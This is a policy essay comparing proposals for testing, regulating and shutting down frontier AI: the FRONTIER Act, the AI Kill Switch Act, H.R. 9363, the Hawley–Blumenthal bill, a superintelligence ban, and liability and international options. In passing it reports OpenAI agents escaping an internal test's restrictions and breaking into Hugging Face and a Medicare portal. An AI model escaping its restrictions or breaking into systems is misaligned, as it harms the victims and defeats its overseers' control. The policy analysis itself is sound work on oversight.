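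But the network has no power over developers. In its founding statement, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) described its members as "technical organisations" that suggest solutions. The network cannot give a member access to a model, and governments can still withhold models from one another. The United States and Britain were both members when the White House reportedly asked developers to keep new models from AISI.

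Agreements between two institutes have the same limit. Britain and Australia agreed on May 25, 2026 to share information about frontier models and possibly exchange staff, according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *UK and Australia pact on fast-moving AI security risks*. OpenAI's agent entered the Medicare portal less than four weeks later. British testers could have warned Australia only if they had known about the breach, which OpenAI itself did not find until August.

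### Should the tester also be the enforcer?

AISI benefits from having no power to punish anyone. A developer can show it an unfinished model, with safeguards removed, without handing evidence to a regulator. The institute can also publish quickly, because its findings have no direct legal consequences and the developer needs no formal hearing. The drawback is that a developer can end the arrangement or ignore the result.

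The AI Office can require an answer and then order a recall or impose a fine. That should make developers take its questions more seriously, but it also gives their lawyers a reason to review every reply. Before imposing a fine, the office must issue preliminary findings and let the developer respond, and a court may then review the whole decision. These protections are appropriate when hundreds of millions of euros are at stake, but they would not suit a six-day test. The compliance dialogues are meant to keep some of the informality, though the developer knows that the same office can later open a case.

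Legal powers like the EU's would not have solved Britain's problem with Mythos 5.1. The EU's powers depend on a company wanting to sell in Europe, and no organization outside the United States had the model. A regulator can keep a dangerous product off its own market, but agents running on American servers can still hack a European hospital.

In November, a committee of British MPs called for a new regulator, separate from AISI, that could require independent checks of safety claims, pause risky training and block a release, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*. Ministers would decide how much risk is acceptable, AISI would supply the technical evidence, and the regulator would enforce the rules. The regulator's powers would apply during development, where the EU's position is uncertain.

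Much would depend on what AISI has to tell the regulator. If AISI passes on everything, developers will soon treat it as part of the regulator and become more guarded. But a regulator that is told nothing will need its own testers, who are scarce, and might approve a model that AISI knows to be dangerous. Parliament could set a threshold, so that AISI keeps ordinary weaknesses confidential while the developer fixes them but must report any result suggesting that a model could seriously help with a weapon or escape control. Developers would then know in advance which findings could stop a release.

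## Proposed structures for coordinating the work

British MPs want one body to test models and another to regulate them. Members of the US Congress have proposed arrangements ranging from a slightly larger Commerce Department center with no regulatory power to a cabinet department whose approval every advanced model would need. None of their bills had become law by early December 2026. Any that don't pass before this Congress ends on January 3, 2027 will lapse, and their sponsors will have to introduce them again.

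### A Commerce center with a legal basis

Congress has never authorized the Commerce center, so a Commerce secretary can rename or shrink it. H.R. 9363, the AI Security and Innovation Act, would give it a legal basis and a fourth name, the Center for AI Security and Innovation. The House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026), the bill's main text, would keep the center in NIST and have it test models under voluntary agreements. The center's director could not make or enforce rules. It would authorize $20 million a year, about twice the center's reported allocation, but appropriators would still have to provide the money. The center's legal basis would expire after five years.

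The director would have to consult the Energy, Defense and Homeland Security departments and the intelligence agencies, and try to consult academics. The White House would have to include the director in any interagency process on AI policy, and the director could send assessments directly to the National Security Council. Such a rule would have made it harder for the administration to bypass the center over Mythos in June. But publishing the assessments would be optional, so officials could still tell the center to stop publishing them.

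Under the bill's strict confidentiality rule, the center could not publish anything a developer supplied without the developer's consent, and no federal, state, local or tribal government could use the information to regulate the developer's related activities. If a developer's files showed that a model gives serious help with a biological weapon, the center could warn the developer and the National Security Council, but a regulator apparently could not base an order on those files. Developers will share more under such a rule, but it gives them the most protection when the findings are most serious. Congress could make an exception for results about weapons or loss of control.

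The House Science Committee approved the bill 29–0, according to its *Full Committee Markup*, and there is no sign of a floor vote since. Members added work on standards for AI agents and on trends in AI that does AI research by itself, which brings the center's work closer to the risk of losing control of AI. Representative Jay Obernolte, the California Republican who offered the main text, withdrew one amendment to raise the authorization to $100 million and another to let the center hire as many technical experts as it needs. The main text allows only 15 under the center's special hiring power.

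Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all endorsed a similar bill in 2024, according to the House Science Committee's *H.R. 9497, AI Advancement and Reliability Act* (2024). Their support could reasonably raise doubts about whether they expect the center to test them rigorously. However, Carnegie Mellon University and the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation also endorsed the bill, and taxpayers would fund the center. Developers are more likely to capture the center through its need for access to their models. A center that needs a developer's next unreleased model has a reason to be gentle about the last one, and H.R. 9363 would not remove that dependence.

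The Federation of American Scientists (FAS), a science policy organization, describes a much larger center, CAISI+, in *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security*. It would have 80 to 150 technical staff and cost $155–275 million to set up and $67–155 million a year to run. Even the lowest annual figure is more than three times what H.R. 9363 would authorize, but Obernolte's $100 million would have been within the range for running costs.

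Under the FAS plan, the center's director would by law be the President's principal adviser on AI risks. The director could put warnings in the President's daily intelligence briefing and call emergency meetings of the National Security Council's senior committees. This would give one official a clear duty to speak up when several agencies each knew part of a danger. The director could not stop the release of a model, but FAS recommends that the White House study whether the center needs further powers, such as subpoenas or guaranteed access to models, and report any gaps to Congress.

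Much of the setup cost would probably go to a secure computing facility. Some tests require a model's weights, and anyone who steals the weights has the model. FAS therefore wants a site that is cut off from outside networks and able to resist attacks by foreign governments. The facility could be small, because testing might need only 128 to 512 advanced chips, while training can take many thousands. Less sensitive tests would run on the national laboratories' computers.

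The Energy Department already has guarded sites with classified computers, and sharing them with Commerce would be cheaper than building a second set. But Energy has promised only its "best effort" to lend Commerce its machines. FAS proposes using the laboratories' facilities first and starting early on a new one, because secure buildings take years to build. This seems sensible, provided Congress checks whether sharing has worked before paying for the new site.

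### Compulsory testing at the Energy Department

The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (U.S. Congress, 2025), a bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, would make testing mandatory and put the Energy Department in charge of it. The bill applies to any company that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations or takes steps to do so. The company would have to join a classified testing program and hand over its code, training data and weights on request. If it refused, it could not release the model and would owe at least $1 million a day.

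The bill bans release only if the developer doesn't take part in the program. A developer that supplied everything the program required could release a model that had done badly on every test. The department would give the developer a formal report on the risks, but the bill doesn't require the developer to act on it. The program would mainly gather evidence for a later law. Within 360 days, the department would have to recommend a permanent system of oversight to Congress. It would also develop options, including nationalization, for use if it seemed likely that AI would match or exceed people at most tasks and be able to escape their control. The program would end after seven years.

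Hawley and Blumenthal include loss of control and deceptive behavior among the dangers to test for, which would make a federal department responsible for both. But their definition of loss of control is too broad. It covers any system that "behaves contrary to its instruction", so a chatbot that ignored a request for a short answer might count. The department would need a stricter working definition, or its statistics would mix trivial errors with dangerous ones.

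Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2025), a blog post, calls the plan regulation in all but name and predicts that it would grow into "an active regulatory effort". Supporters can reply that Congress would control any expansion. For example, the department could not change the 10^26 threshold unless Congress approved the change by joint resolution. The post also objects that the bill provides no new money. That objection is harder to answer, since the testers would have to compete with the Genesis Mission for funds and scientists.

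Genesis also gives the department a conflict of interest. The bill partly addresses this by calling for independent third-party assessments and blind evaluations "to the extent feasible", which university scientists with clearances could carry out. It doesn't separate the testers from the officials who run Genesis, but a short amendment could.

Storing several companies' weights on its computers would also make the department a target for thieves. It has decades of experience guarding weapons data, and it could leave the weights with the developer when a test didn't require moving them. As of June 2026, the bill tracker Legisletter listed no action on *S. 2938* since the Senate referred it to committee on the day Hawley introduced it in September 2025.

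### Reviews with a deadline

On November 10, 2026, Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced the American AI Security Act, which would let federal testers delay the release of AI models. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, Commerce would write the rules, and developers would have to give the NSA access to covered models before releasing or substantially modifying them. The NSA would have 30 days to look for serious cyber, chemical, biological and radiological dangers and could take 30 more. The developer would generally have to carry out the NSA's recommendations before release.

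The obvious drawback is delay, since two months is a long time in this industry. Gottheimer and Lawler limit the delay by letting the developer go ahead if the government misses its deadline. That protects companies from a slow agency, but it could also let dangerous models through whenever the agency is short of staff. Suppose the NSA can review two models at a time and takes the full 60 days for each, so it finishes about 12 a year. If five developers each submit eight new or substantially modified models in a year, 28 of the 40 could go out unreviewed. A rule that lets the NSA review the most worrying models first would help more than a longer deadline.

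Gottheimer argues that outside testers lack the capacity and security clearances to replace a government review. He is right about classified threats, but the NSA has no particular expertise in biology. The bill would work better if the NSA had to bring in the national laboratories for the biological and chemical tests. As MeriTalk describes it, the review would not cover loss of control, and it would come too late to address problems inside a company.

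In September, senators were also negotiating a bill that would let the federal government block AI releases. Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that the draft would impose a duty of care on AI companies and override state AI laws. Semafor described what appears to be the same bill, which Democrat Amy Klobuchar and Republicans Ted Cruz and John Thune were preparing. AI companies and advocacy groups were commenting on the text, which was not yet public. Cruz said the bill was meant to address catastrophic biological or nuclear threats, so it might not cover cyberattacks or loss of control.

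### Licensed verifiers and emergency orders

The FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, would assign most testing to private organizations and reserve emergency powers for the government. Obernolte introduced it with Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, on July 23, 2026, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* shows that it was referred to two House committees. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would write the rules, keep a register of developers, receive incident reports and license the private verifiers.

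The *Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026) describes duties that would depend on a developer's size. Any company that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations would have to report serious incidents and publish information about the model's risks. A company with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years would also need a published safety framework and an annual audit. A company with more than $5 billion in revenue and more than $10 billion in spending would have to hire a licensed verifier, which could see unredacted records at any time. A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the Commerce Secretary.

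The office of Rep. Obernolte says these tiers would spare smaller companies needless paperwork. But because each upper tier requires both revenue and spending, a developer that had spent $20 billion on a model but had almost no revenue would stay in the lowest tier. The *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. Congress, 2026) also lets the Under Secretary raise the thresholds but not lower them. If better training methods made dangerous models possible with less computing power, only Congress could extend the law to cover them.

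The verifiers might resist pressure from their clients better than ordinary auditors do. In the earlier example, an auditor who wrote a harsh report faced an expected loss of $6 million from one client. Under the FRONTIER Act, a verifier can lose its license if the models it approved turn out to be inadequately protected, unless it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix. A verifier with four clients, each paying $5 million a year, would lose $80 million in fees if it lost its license for four years. A lenient report would then have a higher expected loss than a harsh one if the chance of losing the license for it exceeded 7.5%. This deterrent requires the Under Secretary to have enough staff to discover bad verification, and the bill's summary doesn't mention funding for them.

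One weakness is the standard that verifiers would apply. A developer's precautions would be acceptable if the model's expected benefits outweighed its expected catastrophic harm. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion in damage. Its expected damage is $10 billion, so it would pass if the developer could plausibly forecast $50 billion in benefits. Most regulators of dangerous technology also limit how large a risk people may impose on others, and Congress could add such a limit to this standard.

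The Commerce Secretary could suspend a model's development, release or internal use if it posed an imminent catastrophic risk, meaning a foreseeable and material risk that the model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. A provisional order would last 45 days and a final one 90. The developer could demand a hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court. Congress would receive a copy of every order.

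These powers might not have covered the Hugging Face breach, which fell far below those levels of harm. The reporting duty probably would have covered it, because the bill counts loss of control as a serious incident even if nobody is hurt. While OpenAI was still deciding whether to resume the tests, the Under Secretary might then have learned that the company's agents were escaping their restrictions.

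The emergency order would also be the only way for any federal official to restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. That would end improvised interventions like the one in June. *America Is Improvising Its Way Through AI Governance* (Bailey, 2026), an essay for the American Enterprise Institute, explains that the administration ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals. The company could not check nationality in real time, so it withdrew the models completely. Officials never gave a formal reason. Unnamed sources attributed the order to a way around the model's safeguards, but weaker models that had been public since October 2025 had the same vulnerability. Bailey wants the government to settle "who decides, on what evidence, with what notice, and with what recourse", without controlling releases. The FRONTIER Act specifies all four.

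It also concentrates power in the Commerce Secretary, who would appoint the Under Secretary and issue the orders. A Secretary who wanted to punish a company that had fallen out with the President could keep its model off the market for up to 135 days by issuing a provisional order and then a final one. The company would have much better remedies than Anthropic had in June, since a court could review the evidence. Failure to act is harder to correct, because the summary describes no way for outsiders to challenge a Secretary who does nothing about a verifier's warning.

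As introduced, the bill would stop states from imposing new duties on AI developers in risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. This restriction was aimed at the California, New York and Illinois laws. Trahan published a revised outline on November 19 that would keep stricter state laws and override weaker ones, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Lau and colleagues cite a *Politico* report that her version would also require audits and disclosure when AI systems help build new models, and that Obernolte has not yet agreed to the changes.

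### A shutdown power and an investigations board

The AI Kill Switch Act, H.R. 9917, deals only with emergencies. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face breach. Developers would have to keep the ability to shut down their systems and report serious incidents to the Department of Homeland Security within 15 days. After hearing from Commerce and the intelligence agencies, the department could make a company slow or shut down its system. TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* lists the triggers, which include loss of control and unintended conduct that causes at least ten deaths or $100 million in damage. Defying an emergency order could cost a company $20 million a day.

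As Broadband Breakfast points out, the bill might not cover the breach that prompted it. It applies to systems offered to outsiders and excludes incidents during structured testing, but OpenAI's agents escaped from an internal test of an unreleased model. It also applies only to systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to train and earned their operator at least $500 million in the previous year. If the revenue requirement applies to each model separately, a new model would be exempt when its dangers were least familiar. A shutdown order would also do little about a model whose weights thousands of people had already downloaded.

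Homeland Security is a reasonable choice to protect infrastructure during an attack, but it has much less experience testing frontier models than Commerce. The bill's sponsors would address this by requiring it to consult other agencies. But in an emergency, a department that had never tested the model would need days to understand advice that the Commerce center could act on at once. Lieu wants the bill passed before January 3, but it was still in the Homeland Security Committee in late November.

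House Republicans have introduced the ROOT CAUSE Act, which would create a National Cyber and AI Investigations Board within CISA (ExecutiveGov, *House Republicans Introduce Bills to Address AI Cyberthreats*). The board would investigate the causes of major cyber incidents, including attacks linked to AI, and recommend changes. It could not regulate, and nobody would face civil or criminal liability because of its findings, which should make engineers more candid. A companion bill would help staff CISA with specialists from the national laboratories, universities and companies.

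### A council, an office or a department

In April 2024, Senators Mitt Romney, Jack Reed, Jerry Moran and Angus King published a framework for addressing the most extreme AI risks, focusing on biological, chemical, cyber and nuclear threats. They suggested that Congress could give oversight to a coordinating council of agencies, the Department of Commerce, the Department of Energy or a new agency.

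A council would leave specialists where they work and could collect warnings from all of them. But agencies tend to defend their own interests, and a council that needs everyone's agreement may decide nothing until it is too late. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States shows how Congress can reduce the delay. The Treasury Department chairs it, the law sets deadlines for its reviews, and the President can block a deal. An AI council with a permanent chair, deadlines and someone with similar power to make the final decision would be much stronger than TRAINS, which depends on its members' willingness to keep sending people.

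Romney and his colleagues eventually chose an office in the Commerce Department. Their bill, S. 5616, was introduced in Congress in December 2024 and lapsed a few weeks later when the session ended. It covered large data centers as well as models. They wanted to avoid requirements that would "bar new entrants who will help drive innovation and discovery". The Under Secretary proposed in the FRONTIER Act is similar.

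The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, would go much further. It would create a cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence that could inspect models, approve or refuse their development and release, and order dangerous systems disconnected or disabled, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*. Company decision-makers who recklessly broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years. Both versions of the bill are in committee.

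Landes reports in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* that the bill would restrict models trained with more than 10^25 operations until the department's review process was working. That threshold is a tenth of the one in the Hawley–Blumenthal bill. A cluster just large enough to have required reporting under Biden's order could perform 10^25 operations in about 28 hours at full speed.

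The permanent ban on superintelligence depends on defining superintelligence, which is difficult. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) lists some of the bill's criteria, including the ability to speed up AI research, to enter secured systems without authorization and to keep running when a person tries to shut it down. METR has found that AI already speeds up research at Anthropic, and OpenAI's agents have broken into secured systems. If a model had to meet only one or two of the criteria, the ban could cover products already in use.

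Such a department would also take a long time to build, and foreign developers would not have to wait for it. Sanders and Casar can answer that the pause removes the danger in the meantime, at least from American companies, and gives those companies a strong reason to want a working regulator. But an administration that disliked AI could extend the pause by leaving the department understaffed. A deadline for starting reviews would reduce that risk.

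### A government-run project

The government could also build the most advanced AI itself. In November 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a program modeled on the Manhattan Project to develop AI with human-level abilities. A bill from earlier that year would have directed the Energy Department to develop advanced models, datasets and computing infrastructure. According to AGORA's *Department of Energy AI Act*, the bill had a budget of $2.4 billion a year for five years and is now defunct.

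That money comes to $7.2 billion over three years, less than the $10 billion in development spending that would put a company in the FRONTIER Act's top tier. A project meant to overtake every private developer would therefore need far more money, or the government would have to take over the developers' staff and computers.

A single project would let weapons scientists test a model during training without having to negotiate access with a company. It would also have no competitors pressing it to release early. Security might improve too, since the most valuable weights would be in fewer places.

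But the officials responsible for the project's success would also judge its safety, much as the Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated nuclear power. Secrecy would make this worse by keeping most university researchers away from the models. Supporters could add an independent inspector who reports to Congress's intelligence committees. An inspector might catch a concealed test result, but could do much less about a President who wanted to use the country's only frontier AI for his own purposes. It is harder for one person to control several competing developers than a single project.

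### An international body

Scientists called in 2026 for an international body, and the Sanders–Casar bill also seeks agreements to stop anyone abroad from developing superintelligence. National rules cannot fully protect a country from a model trained and run elsewhere, as Australia learned from the Medicare breach.

The International Atomic Energy Agency is a useful but imperfect comparison. Its inspectors check that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons, but they can enter a country only under agreements with its government. Uranium is also easier to track than a model, which fits on a few hard drives. The data centers used to train frontier models are large and use a lot of electricity, so monitoring computing would probably work better than looking for copies of weights.

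Secrecy is also a serious obstacle. The United States is unlikely to let foreign inspectors examine a model that can break into military networks, and China would probably refuse as well. Governments could start with a less sensitive measure, such as a duty to warn one another about escaped AI agents and major vulnerabilities. A small secretariat could run that system without access to model weights, but it would still depend on governments reporting problems at their own companies.

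### Courts and dispersed responsibility

Some proposals would rely on lawsuits instead of a new tester. Crowell & Moring describes two bills that would let people sue the developers and operators of AI agents over hacking: the AI Agent Accountability Act, from Hawley and Democratic Senator Chris Murphy, and Trahan's CLAIM Act. Hugging Face might have had a claim against OpenAI under such a law.

One advantage of liability is that officials don't have to predict which danger will come next, because a developer that expects to pay for any harm has a reason to look for every danger. A lawsuit can also force a company to produce internal records, including the kind that outside investigators of the Hugging Face breach did not get to study.

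Liability works less well for catastrophes, because the damage can exceed what a company is able to pay and because payment cannot undo harm such as an epidemic. A company worth $200 billion that caused $1 trillion in damage could pay only a fifth of it. If the chance of such a disaster were 1%, the expected harm would be $10 billion, but the company's expected loss would be at most $2 billion. Compulsory insurance would help because insurers would demand tests before covering a model, but they would also limit their payouts.

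There is also a good case for leaving testing itself dispersed. In June, officials reportedly told the Commerce center to stop publishing model assessments, but they had no such authority over METR, British testers or university researchers. A single national agency with all the staff and data would have been much easier to silence. Different institutions also notice different things. State laws took effect while Congress was still debating.

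Bailey sees the state laws as a harmful result of federal disorder, because companies may have to follow 50 different sets of rules. This is a fair objection to having 50 different forms for reporting incidents, but a weaker one to having several independent testers, since companies can give them all the same documents.

### Which tasks would have an owner

In the table, "none" means a proposal adds no public owner for the task, and "open" means a later statute or treaty would have to name one.

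| Proposal | Knowing what is being built | Assessing it | Deciding on its release | Responding to incidents | Answering for the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commerce center in law (H.R. 9363) | None | Commerce center, if developers agree | None | None | Center reports to Congress |
| CAISI+ | None | Commerce center | None | Center warns the President | Center reports to Congress |
| Energy Department testing (S. 2938) | Energy Department | Energy Department | None, if the developer takes part | None | Developers pay for withholding information; department reports to Congress |
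| American AI Security Act | NSA, before release | NSA | NSA, if it meets the deadline | None | Open |
| FRONTIER Act | Under Secretary | Licensed verifiers | Commerce Secretary, in emergencies | Under Secretary and Commerce Secretary | Developers face penalties; courts and Congress check the Secretary |
| AI Kill Switch Act | None | None | None | Homeland Security | Developers face penalties |
| Department of AI | The department | The department | The department | The department | Decision-makers face prison; the department's head answers to the President and Congress |
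| Coordinating council | Open | Open | Open | Open | Open |
| Government-run project | The project | The project | The President or a department | The project | Open |
| International body | Open | Open | Open | Open | Open |
| Liability bills | None | None | None | None | Courts |

Several of the bills could work together, but Congress would have to reconcile them first. H.R. 9363 and the FRONTIER Act, both from Obernolte, would put a tester and a regulator in the same department. But the confidentiality rule in H.R. 9363 would apparently stop the Commerce Secretary from basing an emergency order on what a developer had shown the center, so the Secretary would have to wait for a private verifier to find the same danger.

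The FRONTIER Act would do the most for a university team that suspected a model was helping with biological weapons, but only if the team was working for a verifier. A verifier could subcontract specialized parts of an assessment to the team, and would have to tell the Secretary within 72 hours if it agreed that the danger was imminent. A team working independently would still have to decide whom to notify.

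### Congress's own divisions

Congress divides responsibility for AI among its committees much as the executive branch divides it among agencies. The House sent the FRONTIER Act to its energy and science committees, the Kill Switch Act to homeland security, and Gottheimer's bill to energy and intelligence. Each committee knows the agencies it oversees best and may prefer to assign the work to them.

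In October, Hakeem Jeffries, who is due to become House speaker in January, had not ruled out a special AI committee, but some incoming committee leaders have lobbied against one to protect their own authority, Lau and colleagues report. In the Senate, Chris Van Hollen supported a joint committee with the House, but he lost the Democratic leadership race to Chuck Schumer, who has not taken a position. More than two dozen House members have joined a new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which plans to assess the causes of AI incidents and advise Congress. It can draw on its members' contacts in industry and the intelligence agencies, but it has no subpoena power.

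Democrats will have at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. If President Trump vetoed a bill and every member voted, they would need 31 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators to override him.
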